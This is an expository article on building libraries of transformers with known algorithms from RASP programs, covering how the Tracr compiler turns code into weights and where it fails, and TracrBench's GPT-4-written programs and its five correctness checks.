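# Libraries of transformers with known algorithms, built from language-model-written RASP code

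## Transformers built to run a known algorithm

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a result at every position. Almost every large language model is one. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

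Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithm a neural network runs from the network's internals. A typical explanation describes what particular components do, for example that some detect a repeated name and others copy the other name to the output. Such an explanation may fit every experiment its discoverers ran and still be wrong. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, observe that it is usually unclear whether an interpretation of a trained model succeeded, because the program the model learned is unknown. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), lists among the field's main problems the lack of accepted metrics and the difficulty of distinguishing an account of the real computation from a narrative that people have imposed on it.

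The tests that researchers use to check explanations have the same weakness. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that before researchers trust a test, they must show that it accepts true explanations and rejects false ones. To do this, they need models whose true explanations are already known.

Researchers can get a transformer with a known algorithm by choosing the algorithm first, then either building a transformer that runs it or training one to follow it. The result is called a ground-truth model, and a library is a collection of these models, each stored with the program it implements. The main libraries so far start from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer.

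### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible output token.

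Layers come in two kinds, and they alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, and these are the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a score against the positions available to it, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages what it finds at those positions, using those weights. If $x$ is the matrix of residual vectors, with one row per position, the weights and the head's output are

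$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{T}), \qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV}.$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where each position reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from there. The reading position supplies a *query*, and the position being read supplies a *key*.

The other kind is the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP. It applies the same function to each position's vector, without access to the vectors at other positions. The function is a matrix multiplication, then a simple nonlinear step, then another matrix multiplication.

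A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Circuit discovery methods search a model for circuits automatically. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing each outside component's output with something uninformative, such as its average over other inputs (mean ablation) or its output on one different input (resample ablation). If the remaining components still do the task, the circuit is faithful.

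### Why a circuit found by hand is a weak answer key

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In the standard example, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how it does so by working back from the output. On the paper's account, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes, including "duplicate token" heads that detect the repetition, "S-inhibition" heads that steer attention away from the repeated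 name, and "name mover" heads that copy the remaining name to the output. With all the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average margin between the right name and the wrong one.

Other researchers have since used this circuit as a reference for checking their own tools and methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, describes the indirect-object task as the most replicated one in the circuit-discovery literature and checks its implementations against the published heads. *S^3martCirc* (2026) treats the published circuit as ground truth and ranks discovery methods by the percentage of it that each one recovers.

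Wang and colleagues claimed less than that for the circuit. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been mostly idle took over the copying. They then ran a harsher test: if the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both equally. The effects roughly matched for randomly chosen sets of heads, but differed by up to 87% of the original margin for sets they had searched for to break the match. They also did not examine the feed-forward layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of these layers after the first.

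Gupta and colleagues resample-ablated GPT-2 small's components one at a time over 10,000 samples of the task and recorded how often the output changed, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Components in the published circuit averaged 0.028, and components outside it averaged 0.009. A quarter of the components in the circuit scored about 0.008 or less, and 0.008 is the median outside it, so some components outside the circuit affect the output more than some inside it. These figures exclude the first feed-forward layer, which scored 0.999. Wang and colleagues had not studied that layer, and the version of the circuit that others use for grading does not include it.

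A low score for a single head does not prove that the head is irrelevant, because in a model with backup heads, knocking out one head at a time understates what each contributes. Wang and colleagues may therefore still have picked out the right heads. But the measurement makes their circuit a poor standard for judging discovery methods, because if a method returns a head that is missing from the published list, nobody can tell whether the method or the list is wrong.

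More recent evidence suggests that the list is missing some heads. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes as well as its successes. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so in most of these cases the circuit gave the right answer where the model had given the wrong one. With resample ablation, agreement on the wrong answers rose to 40.6%, but agreement on the correct ones fell somewhat. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads and restored 63 combinations of head and position. On a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts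 fell by less than half a percentage point. Much of what makes GPT-2 small err on this task therefore lies outside the circuit that others have been grading against.

Published labels for components can also be unreliable. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that explains circuit components and compared its explanations with those in six published analyses. One head in another small model, Pythia-160M, had the published label "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary text samples it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that the language model behind their agent had memorised at least one of the published analyses. Famous circuits therefore have another drawback as tests of language models, whose training data may already include the answers.

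### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

A constructed model avoids these difficulties because its algorithm is chosen before the model is built. Constructing one requires a way to write algorithms that a transformer can run. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced a programming language that does this, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). They proposed it for theoretical work. Researchers had long reasoned about recurrent networks, an older design, by comparing them with finite-state machines, but they had no such counterpart for transformers.

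For an input of length $n$, a RASP program handles only two kinds of object: sequences of length $n$ and true/false tables of size $n \times n$. RASP provides two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on). The programmer makes everything else with a few operations.

| RASP | What it does | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | Give the input symbols and their positions | The vectors that enter the first layer |
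| Element-wise operation | Applies a function at each position separately | Feed-forward layer |
| `select` | Compares two sequences and makes a selector, a true/false table of which positions each position reads from | Attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | Averages the values that a selector picks out | The averaging step of an attention head |
| `selector_width` | Counts how many positions each position has selected | Attention followed by a feed-forward step |

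`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and returns a table with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it might read from. For example, `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, in each position's row, that position and all earlier ones. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions in each row, so the values [10, 20, 30] become [10, 15, 20]. If a row has no marked positions, `aggregate` returns a default value for that row, normally 0.

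RASP's selectors correspond closely to attention patterns. A head produces a selector's pattern if the selected pairs all get the same high score and the unselected pairs get strongly negative scores, because softmax then spreads the weight evenly over the selected positions. Element-wise operations correspond more loosely to feed-forward layers. RASP allows practically any element-wise function, on the grounds that a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate it, but Weiss and colleagues put no limit on how large that layer may need to be.

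Counting takes a trick, since a head whose weights add up to one can average but cannot add. Suppose that every input begins with a special marker token. The program extends the selector so that each position also selects the marker, and then averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. A position that has selected $k$ ordinary tokens gets $1/(k+1)$. An element-wise operation inverts that number and subtracts 1, which leaves $k$. `selector_width` is shorthand for this procedure. (Without a marker the same idea works, but it needs a second selector.)

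RASP has no loops or branches that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step until some condition holds. A programmer can write "this value if the condition holds, otherwise that one", but the program computes both values either way and then chooses between them at each position. Every input of a given length goes through the same operations in the same order, and a longer input gets no extra steps.

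### Sorting three numbers

A RASP program can, for example, sort a list without duplicates by counting how many elements are smaller than each element, because that count equals the element's place in the sorted order. Most textbook methods instead compare two elements, swap them if necessary and repeat until nothing changes, which RASP doesn't allow. The RASP program, adapted from the version by Lindner and colleagues, takes four lines.

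```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
place   = selector_width(smaller)
fetch   = select(place, indices, ==)
result  = aggregate(fetch, tokens)
```

(Lindner and colleagues print the first comparison as `<=`, but their explanation counts strictly smaller elements, and so does this version.)

For the input [3, 1, 2], the first line compares every element with every other. In the table below, T means that the column's element is smaller than the row's.

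| `smaller` | 3 | 1 | 2 | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0, holding 3 | F | T | T | 2 |
| Position 1, holding 1 | F | F | F | 0 |
| Position 2, holding 2 | F | T | F | 1 |

The second line counts the T's in each row, which gives [2, 0, 1]. With the marker trick, position 0 selects the marker, the 1 and the 2, gets an average of 1/3, and recovers the count as 3 − 1 = 2. These counts are the target positions, so 3 belongs at position 2, 1 at position 0 and 2 at position 1.

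The third line makes a second selector, in which each output position looks for the element whose target equals its own index.

| `fetch` | 3 (target 2) | 1 (target 0) | 2 (target 1) | Value fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | F | T | F | 1 |
| Position 1 | F | F | T | 2 |
| Position 2 | T | F | F | 3 |

Each row contains exactly one T, so the fourth line averages a single number for each row, and the output is [1, 2, 3]. Here, position 0 has to read from positions to its right. RASP permits this because Weiss and colleagues modelled transformer encoders, in which every position can read every other. In GPT-2, a position can read only itself and earlier positions.

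The program fails when the input contains duplicates. In [2, 1, 2], both 2s have one smaller element, so both get target position 1. Position 1 outputs their average, 2. No element has target position 2, so that position outputs the default, 0, and the result is [1, 2, 0]. The sorting program of Weiss and colleagues avoids this by treating the earlier of two equal elements as the smaller.

The program also determines the layout of a transformer that runs it. One attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it compute the counts. A second attention layer moves the elements, and it has to come later because it needs the counts. In the model that Lindner and colleagues built from their version, the last feed-forward layer does nothing. Because the correct circuit is known, researchers can count a circuit-discovery method's mistakes, such as leaving out one of the first three layers or including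 the fourth.

A transformer that is merely trained to sort does not come with a known algorithm, as an experiment by Weiss and colleagues shows. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 100 tokens, drawn from an alphabet of 100 symbols. Their RASP program for sorting needs two attention layers. Transformers of that size reached 99.8% accuracy on average, and transformers with one layer removed still reached 99.0%. In these smaller models, attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input. Weiss and colleagues inferred that the models had learned a different algorithm, something like a bucket sort, which counts how often each symbol occurs and then reads the sorted list off the counts. To make a trained transformer follow the RASP program, they had to add a penalty during training for attention patterns that departed from the program's selectors. The resulting model reached 99.0%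 accuracy, with attention patterns that resembled the intended ones.

### From programs to a library

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a RASP program needs, but did not convert programs into weights. Lindner and colleagues did this with Tracr, which compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer without training. The result is called a compiled transformer. A useful library needs many of them, but Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) found in *TracrBench* that writing RASP by hand is slow and hard to learn, even for people who program well in ordinary languages. They therefore asked language models to write the programs.

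## How Tracr turns RASP code into weights, and where it fails

A RASP program can join a library of compiled transformers only if Tracr compiles it correctly. Tracr rejects some working programs and turns others into transformers that give different outputs from the original programs, sometimes without an error message. Most of these failures come from the way Tracr stores a program's variables as vectors.

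A short program by Lindner and colleagues shows how the compiler works. At every position, it computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To compile it, Tracr also needs the vocabulary, meaning every token that may occur, and a maximum input length. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and x and the maximum length is 4.

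### From code to weights in six steps

Tracr first turns the program into a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with arrows from the operations whose results it uses. The graph starts at `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the output, `frac`.

In the second step, Tracr works through the graph from the inputs and lists the values each variable can take. Here `tokens` has four possible values, `indices` runs from 0 to 3, and `is_x` is 0 or 1. When an operation combines two variables, Tracr applies it to every pair of listed values, including pairs that never occur together. If a program subtracts each digit from 9 and then adds the digit back, the result is always 9, but Tracr lists all 19 sums from 0 to 18.

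Tracr needs these lists because it stores variables as categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical. A categorical variable gets one dimension of the residual stream for each value on its list, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the rest. The numbers 2 and 3 are then two different directions, and the vectors don't encode that 3 is larger than 2. A numerical variable takes up a single dimension and stores the number as a magnitude. In the example, `is_x` and `frac` are numerical because a head can average magnitudes.

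The third step turns each node into a piece of a transformer, using designs that Lindner and colleagues worked out by hand. A selector becomes the $W_{QK}$ matrix of an attention head, and the matching `aggregate` becomes $W_{OV}$. Since the keys and queries are categorical, $W_{QK}$ can store the comparison's result for every pair of values, which gives selected positions a score of 100 and unselected ones a score of 0.

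Every input must also begin with a start token, which scores 50. When the position holding "c" computes its average, three positions score 100 and get a weight of 1/3 each, while the start token gets less than $10^{-22}$, so the head returns (1 + 0 + 0)/3. If a row selects nothing, the start token has the highest score and gets almost all the weight. Lindner and colleagues explain in Tracr's documentation that without the start token, such a row would behave like one that selects everything. For `selector_width`, Tracr raises the start token's score to 100, which produces the $1/(k+1)$ used for counting.

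Element-wise operations become feed-forward layers. If the variables are categorical, the layer is a lookup table. For a function $f$ of two variables, the hidden layer has one unit for every pair of values $(i, j)$:

$$h_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + y_j - 1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The term $x_i$ is 1 if the first variable has value $i$, and $y_j$ is 1 if the second has value $j$, so only the unit for the input's pair of values outputs 1. The second matrix then writes $f(i, j)$ into the residual stream. For a function of one numerical variable, the hidden layer instead divides the number line into buckets around the listed values, and the second matrix writes the answer for the bucket that contains the input.

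In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers. It finds the longest path from the input to each node, so that everything a node depends on comes earlier, and then merges layers where a simple rule allows it. The result is correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary. In the fifth step, Tracr builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own dimensions, which it reserves through the whole network even if only one layer uses them. In the sixth step, it writes out the weight matrices in the format of a standard GPT-style transformer without layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most real models include).

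The example compiles to four layers and 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the inputs. The first layer does nothing, because the architecture must start with attention and this program starts with an element-wise operation. The second layer computes `is_x`, the third computes `frac`, and the fourth also does nothing.

### What Tracr accepts

Tracr supports only part of RASP.

| | Full RASP | Tracr |
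|---|---|---|
| Input | Any tokens, any length | A fixed vocabulary and maximum length, with a start token in front; the program has to use `tokens` |
| `select` | Any keys and queries; selectors combine with "and", "or" and "not" | Categorical keys and queries, with one variable on each side |
| `aggregate` on a categorical variable | Averages whatever a row selects | All the positions that a row selects must hold the same value; an empty row gives None |
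| `aggregate` on a numerical variable | Averages any numbers | Averages only 0s and 1s; an empty row gives 0 |
| Element-wise operation on two variables | Any function | Any function if everything is categorical; only weighted sums if everything is numerical |

A program can convert between the two encodings with a one-input element-wise operation, but `tokens` and `indices` themselves are always categorical.

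Tracr restricts how selectors can be combined partly for mathematical reasons. "Not" is easy, because the programmer can negate the comparison. For "and", Tracr could add the two $W_{QK}$ matrices. Before the multiplication by 100, a position that meets both conditions would then score 2 and a position that meets one would score 1, so a start token at 1.5 would fall between them. The same sum fails for "or", because positions that meet both conditions outscore those that meet one and softmax gives them all the weight, although "or" should weight both kinds equally. Lindner and colleagues proved that when the two selectors compare unrelated variables, no single head can compute their "or", except for a narrow class of selectors. They left out combined selectors except where both conditions compare the same two variables.

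A program can avoid this by joining variables before the comparison. The sorting program in the previous section fails on ties, as in [2, 1, 2]. The original RASP version breaks ties with a combined selector, which Tracr does not accept. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the index to each element. With a multiple of 0.1, the keys become 2.0, 1.1 and 2.2, which an ordinary selector can sort because no two are equal.

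The direction of attention can also change what a program computes. By default, each position in a compiled model can attend to the whole input. Tracr can instead build models like GPT-2, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, but some programs then need rewriting. For example, the usual program for computing the input's length would count only the tokens up to the current position.

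### Code that works and a transformer that doesn't

Tracr catches most violations of these rules before compiling. Others depend on the input, and the compiler's documentation warns that these can cause silent errors. A user of the code-hosting site GitHub, langosco (2023), in *RASP validator fails for some programs*, posted an example that computes a running sum by taking the average so far and multiplying it by the number of tokens:

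```
before = select(indices, indices, <=)
means  = aggregate(before, tokens)
sums   = means * (indices + 1)
```

This works when run as RASP code. For [1, 3, 2], the means are 1, 2, 2 and the sums are 1, 4, 6. In the compiled model, `tokens` is categorical, so at the second position the head averages the directions for 1 and 3. The result has half of each and nothing in the direction for 2, the correct mean. The lookup table for multiplication then activates two units at 0.5, one for 1 × 2 and one for 3 × 2. The model writes 0.5 to each of the answers 2 and 6, and nothing to the correct answer, 4.

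Tracr has a validator that can run a program on a sample input and check for this problem, but langosco reported that it seemed to miss this case. In the final version of the code, the result depends on the sample, because the validator raises an error if an average is not one of the values in the sequence. It flags the program on [1, 3], where the average, 2, is not in the sequence, but passes it on [1, 3, 2], where it is.

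Converting the tokens to a numerical variable does not help, because Tracr averages only 0s and 1s. The program has to count instead. For a vocabulary of 1, 2 and 3, this version works:

```
def count(v):
    key = indices if tokens == v else 99
    return selector_width(select(key, indices, <=))

sums = count(1) + 2*count(2) + 3*count(3)
```

A position that holds the value `v` gets its own index as its key. Every other position gets 99, which is beyond the maximum length, so no position selects it. Each count is therefore the number of `v`s so far. If the programmer marks the counts as numerical, Tracr accepts the weighted sum. At the second position of [1, 3, 2], this gives 1 + 3 = 4. The repaired program needs one attention head for each value in the vocabulary, instead of the original's single head.

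Empty selections cause a different error. langosco, in *Invalid compilation caused by categorical Aggregate with default=None*, gives a program in which each token names a position to read from, and the program follows these pointers twice:

```
sel    = select(indices, tokens, ==)
hop    = aggregate(sel, indices)
result = aggregate(sel, hop)
```

For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the last token points to position 4, which does not exist. The code returns [2, 3, None, None], but the compiled model returns [2, 3, 0, 1], and the validator reports no error. Tracr has no dimension for None, so an empty selection leaves all of the variable's dimensions almost exactly zero. The final decoding step still picks the largest dimension, so it outputs an ordinary number. langosco suggests that the model converts None to 0, which explains the third output but not the fourth. The 1 probably comes from the tiny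 weights that softmax leaves on unselected positions, because these add equal amounts to the dimensions for 1, 2 and 3, and the decoder picks the first of them.

The programmer cannot repair this afterwards with a rule such as "if the value is None, write −1", because None passes through later RASP operations unchanged. The program has to avoid the empty selection, for example by redirecting pointers that run off the end to position 0 and recording the redirect in a separate variable. Tracr's tests do not expose the problem, because they skip every position where the right answer is None.

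Other programs fail because Tracr evaluates functions on values that no real input produces. For example, a program can use `selector_width` to compute the length of its input. This length is always at least 1, but Tracr lists the possible values of `selector_width` as 0 up to the maximum length. If the program divides by the length, Tracr tries to divide by zero during compilation, although this never happens when the program runs on a real input. The final version of Tracr logs a warning and assumes that the case never occurs, which is correct here, but it does this only for arithmetic errors. Python's standard logarithm function raises a different type of error at zero, so a program that takes the logarithm of the length fails to compile. Thurnherr and Scheurer compile every candidate program for TracrBench partly to expose errors of this kind.

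Numerical variables also introduce approximation error. The edges of the buckets are steep but not vertical, so a number close to an edge can produce a value between two answers. Raising one setting makes the edges steeper, but setting it too high causes numerical problems because the weights become large. Numerical outputs pass Tracr's tests if they are within 0.5% of the correct value.

A larger error comes from the lists of values. For averages, the published code lists 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on but leaves out fractions such as 2/3, although Lindner and colleagues write that each list is sure to include every value a variable takes. Suppose a program extends the first example by testing whether more than half of the tokens so far are "x". After x, x, a the fraction is 2/3. The nearest listed value is 1/2, so 2/3 falls into the bucket for 1/2 and the model outputs "no". Comparing two counts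 avoids this error because Tracr's list of possible counts is complete.

### How lookup tables grow

Some programs compile correctly but produce models too large to use. If one categorical variable has $m$ values and another has $n$, the lookup table for a function of both needs $m \times n$ hidden units, so combining 100 tokens with 100 positions takes 10,000. The result can have up to $m \times n$ values, each of which needs its own dimension in the residual stream and becomes an input to the next table.

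Tracr's element-wise operations take at most two inputs, so a function of four variables needs a chain of three operations. Suppose a program has to combine four digits that it has copied to the same position. The table below compares a function that must keep every combination distinct, such as reading the digits as a four-digit number, with one that only adds the digits.

| Step | Hidden units, all combinations | Values of the result | Hidden units, sum | Values of the result |
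|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two digits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19 |
| Third digit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 190 | 28 |
| Fourth digit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 280 | 37 |

In the first case, the digits and the three results take up 11,140 dimensions. The last feed-forward layer needs an 11,140 by 10,000 matrix and another of the same size to write the answer back, which makes about 223 million weights, almost all of them zero. The sum needs 124 dimensions and about 70,000 weights in the same layer. These counts leave out the dimensions for positions and the start token. The transformer format uses one hidden width for all its feed-forward layers, so a single large table widens all of them. With three such layers, the first model has about 670 million feed-forward weights.

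Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench describes models with up to 2.7 million parameters, compiled for inputs of at most 10 tokens.

Workarounds for Tracr's other restrictions can make the size problem worse. Sorting with duplicates requires one key for every combination of element and index. Weiss and colleagues trained their sorting models with an alphabet of 100 symbols and inputs of up to 100 tokens, a scale that would require 10,000 keys. Joining variables to imitate a combined selector also multiplies the number of values.

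### Which programs a library loses

These failures usually rule out one way of writing a program, but the task can still be programmed another way. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few. But rewriting a program this way requires knowing what the compiler does. A language model that has learned only what RASP code means can easily write a running sum as an average times a count. That program will give the right answers when run as code, then fail the checks on the compiled transformer in Thurnherr and Scheurer's five-step test.

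Programs are most likely to fail if they take means of arbitrary numbers, multiply numerical variables, select by several conditions at once, or search for something that may be missing and then use the result. Functions of many variables work only with small vocabularies and short inputs, unless they reduce the number of values at each step, as addition does. A library built with Tracr will therefore tend to consist of exact operations on short sequences of symbols.

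Few of these limits apply to transformers in general. An attention head can average any numbers, but Tracr allows only 0s and 1s because nobody wrote the code to list the possible averages of other values. Tracr's function for building attention heads can already output a chosen default value when a selection is empty, but the compiler does not let programs use this for categorical variables. Tracr's developers left out several improvements because each would have taken time and made the compiler more complicated.

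The start token and the missing "or" have more to do with transformers themselves. The start token is needed because softmax weights always sum to one. The proof about "or" applies to any single head that reads the two selectors' variables from separate dimensions, but a whole transformer can still compute "or" if an earlier feed-forward layer combines the variables.

The size problem comes mostly from how Tracr compiles functions, rather than from the functions themselves. An arbitrary function of two variables can have a different output for each of its $m \times n$ input pairs, and any network would have to store these somehow, but most functions people write have more structure. Lindner and colleagues trained a compressed version of their sorting model that still sorted almost perfectly. It appeared to store each element's target position as a single number, whereas Tracr had used one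 dimension per position.

Tracr's owner archived its repository on 10 April 2025. Anyone who wants a library without these gaps now has to modify a copy or use another compiler, such as *ALTA*, which also supports loops.

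## TracrBench: programs written by GPT-4 and checked by tests

TracrBench contains 121 RASP programs, each stored with the transformer that Tracr compiles from it. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs and people wrote the other 72. Thurnherr and Scheurer wanted to find out whether language models could produce such libraries on demand. In 2024, seven models attempted 101 tasks from the finished library, and the best solved only 57.

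### Building the library

Thurnherr and Scheurer started with 121 short descriptions of simple algorithms, most of which they chose from suggestions by language models. Every algorithm turns one list into another of the same length. One replaces each element with the parity of its index, so [5, 5, 5, 5] becomes [0, 1, 0, 1].

A January 2024 version of GPT-4 then attempted every task. Thurnherr and Scheurer ran its programs through five automatic checks, verified the results by hand and found 49 correct programs. They wrote the remaining 72 themselves. They then set aside 20 programs as prompt examples and used the other 101 tasks to evaluate language models. An April 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo solved 57 of these.

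The paper's abstract conflates the two results by linking the manual work to GPT-4-turbo's failures on the 101 tasks, which would mean that people wrote only 44 programs. The rise from 49 of 121 (40%) to 57 of 101 (56%) is also a poor measure of progress between the two versions of GPT-4, because the later version was tested on fewer tasks and was given 20 examples from the finished library.

### What the prompt contained

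The prompt began with a guide to RASP that explained its main operations: `select`, `aggregate`, `selector_width` and the two element-wise operations, Map and SequenceMap. It also included the Tracr source code that defines them. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried the prompt with zero, one and 20 example programs.

TracrBench used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Each model had to restate the task with a new example, plan the program and check the plan against the source code before writing the program.

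The prompt also included some of the compiler's rules. Models were supposed to use `aggregate` to move single elements, not average several, to leave its default value at None, and to give every loop a fixed length. A model that followed the first rule would not write the running-sum program that Tracr compiles incorrectly.

Some of the guidance was wrong, however. To demonstrate the answer format, the prompt worked through a program that finds the largest element of a list. In the notation of the earlier examples, it reads:

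```
leq    = select(tokens, tokens, <=)
count  = selector_width(leq)
length = map(len, tokens)
top    = select(count, length, ==)
result = aggregate(top, tokens)
```

The program's algorithm is correct, but its third line causes an error. For each element, the program counts how many elements are no larger, and for the largest element this count equals the length of the list. In [1, 2, 6, −2, 1] the counts are 3, 4, 5, 1 and 3, so every position would fetch the 6. The third line, however, applies Python's `len` function to each element separately, which fails because a single number has no length. A correct version would get the list's length by applying `selector_width` to a selector that marks every position. The demonstration includes a review of the plan, which concludes that no changes are necessary.

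Thurnherr and Scheurer did not measure how much this mistake affected the results. It probably mattered most for models that saw no other examples. The prompt mentions an example program called `make_length`, so models that received the full set of examples may have had a correct version to copy.

### The five checks

A program counted as correct only if it passed all five checks, which ran in the order below.

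| Check | Procedure | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the code | Execute the program as RASP code | A parameter that the model made up, or `len` applied to a number |
| 2. Test the code | Compare its outputs with those of a hand-written Python function on 1,000 random lists of 1 to 10 elements | A sorting program that fails on duplicates |
| 3. Validate | Run Tracr's validator | An average that is not among the values in the list |
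| 4. Compile | Build the transformer's weights | A division by zero that occurs only during compilation |
| 5. Test the transformer | Run the compiled model on the same 1,000 lists and compare it with the code | A running sum that the validator missed |

Only the second check tests whether the program solves the right task. The last three compare the transformer with the code, so a program that solves the wrong problem would pass them. The fifth check is there to catch errors that Tracr's validator sometimes misses, such as faulty running sums. A compiled model with that fault would almost certainly give a wrong answer on at least one of the 1,000 lists.

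Three of the tasks require None as the answer for short lists. One, for example, asks for the second element, which a one-element list doesn't have. If all lengths are equally likely, a tenth of the test lists have one element. Tracr cannot represent None, so a strict comparison would reject correct programs for these tasks. The fifth check presumably skips positions where the expected answer is None, as Tracr's own tests do.

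In the evaluation, each model had up to five attempts at a task, and one success counted as solving it. Every attempt started from scratch, without error messages or failed tests from previous attempts.

### What 1,000 random tests can establish

With ten possible tokens, there are more than 11 billion lists of up to ten elements, of which the checks try 1,000. If a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction $p$ of the lists that the test generator produces, it passes 1,000 independent tests with probability

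$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

| Share of lists with a wrong answer | Chance of passing all the tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

The tests therefore reject programs that are often wrong, but they can easily miss faults that appear only on rare inputs. Repeated attempts make a miss more likely, because a model that makes a different small mistake each time has five chances to produce a faulty program that passes.

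One of the 121 tasks is to check whether a list is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. If the test lists contain random digits and every length from 1 to 10 is equally likely, about 122 of 1,000 lists will be palindromes, but 100 of these will have one element and another 20 will have two or three. Only one in 1,000 lists of six or seven digits is a palindrome, and the proportion is even lower for longer lists. A program that handles lists of up to five elements correctly and returns "no" for all longer ones would therefore pass all 1,000 tests about 80% of the time.

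Hand-picked inputs are an easy way to cover cases that random tests are likely to miss. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. His test program uses 10,000 random pairs and 10 extreme cases, including sums with the longest possible chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1. A random pair has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a chain, in which the last digits produce a carry and every other column passes it on.

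Shorter inputs would also help. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and at most five elements per list, there are only 111,110 possible lists, few enough to test every one.

Programs could also be checked by proof. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents an automatic method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a restricted RASP dialect based on counting. The method can check, for example, whether two programs accept exactly the same inputs. No such method can settle every case, because C-RASP programs take inputs of any length and some questions about them are undecidable. Tracr fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length, so such questions about a TracrBench program could always be settled by trying every input, given enough time.

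*The Shape of a Program* (2026) uses a weaker test for RASP programs than TracrBench does. It describes a system that reconstructs a program from six records of its runs. A reconstructed RASP program counts as correct if it reproduces every output in those records, and it isn't tested on any other inputs.

#### When the reference is wrong

The second check is also only as reliable as the Python function that supplies the right answers. Thurnherr and Scheurer print a RASP program that tests whether each element is prime, to illustrate how much ordinary Python such a program can contain. Its Python function `primecheck` tries every divisor from 2 up to, but not including, half the number (rounded down). It returns 0 if any of them divides the number and 1 otherwise, and a single Map applies it to every token.

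The program labels 4 as prime. Half of 4 is 2, so the function tries no divisors and returns 1. It gives the same wrong answer for 0 and 1. With a correct reference function, random tests would expose these errors almost immediately, as long as the vocabulary includes those numbers. But if someone wrote the reference by copying `primecheck`, the program would match it on every input.

A model with a mistake of this kind can still serve as ground truth. A researcher testing a circuit-discovery method needs to know what the transformer computes, and the stored program still provides that if it and the transformer both treat 4 as prime. Errors in translating code to weights matter more, because the program then describes a different computation from the one in the model. They can also carry over to other models, since Gupta and colleagues later trained 59 more on circuits from TracrBench.

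#### The same outputs from different algorithms

Even if a program gives the correct output on every input, tests of its output can't determine which algorithm it uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the other two count to detect duplicates. They then produced 100 transformers for each program, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

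They compared the models' internal activations using a score that is near 1 when two groups of models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Models that behaved almost identically could therefore work quite differently inside.

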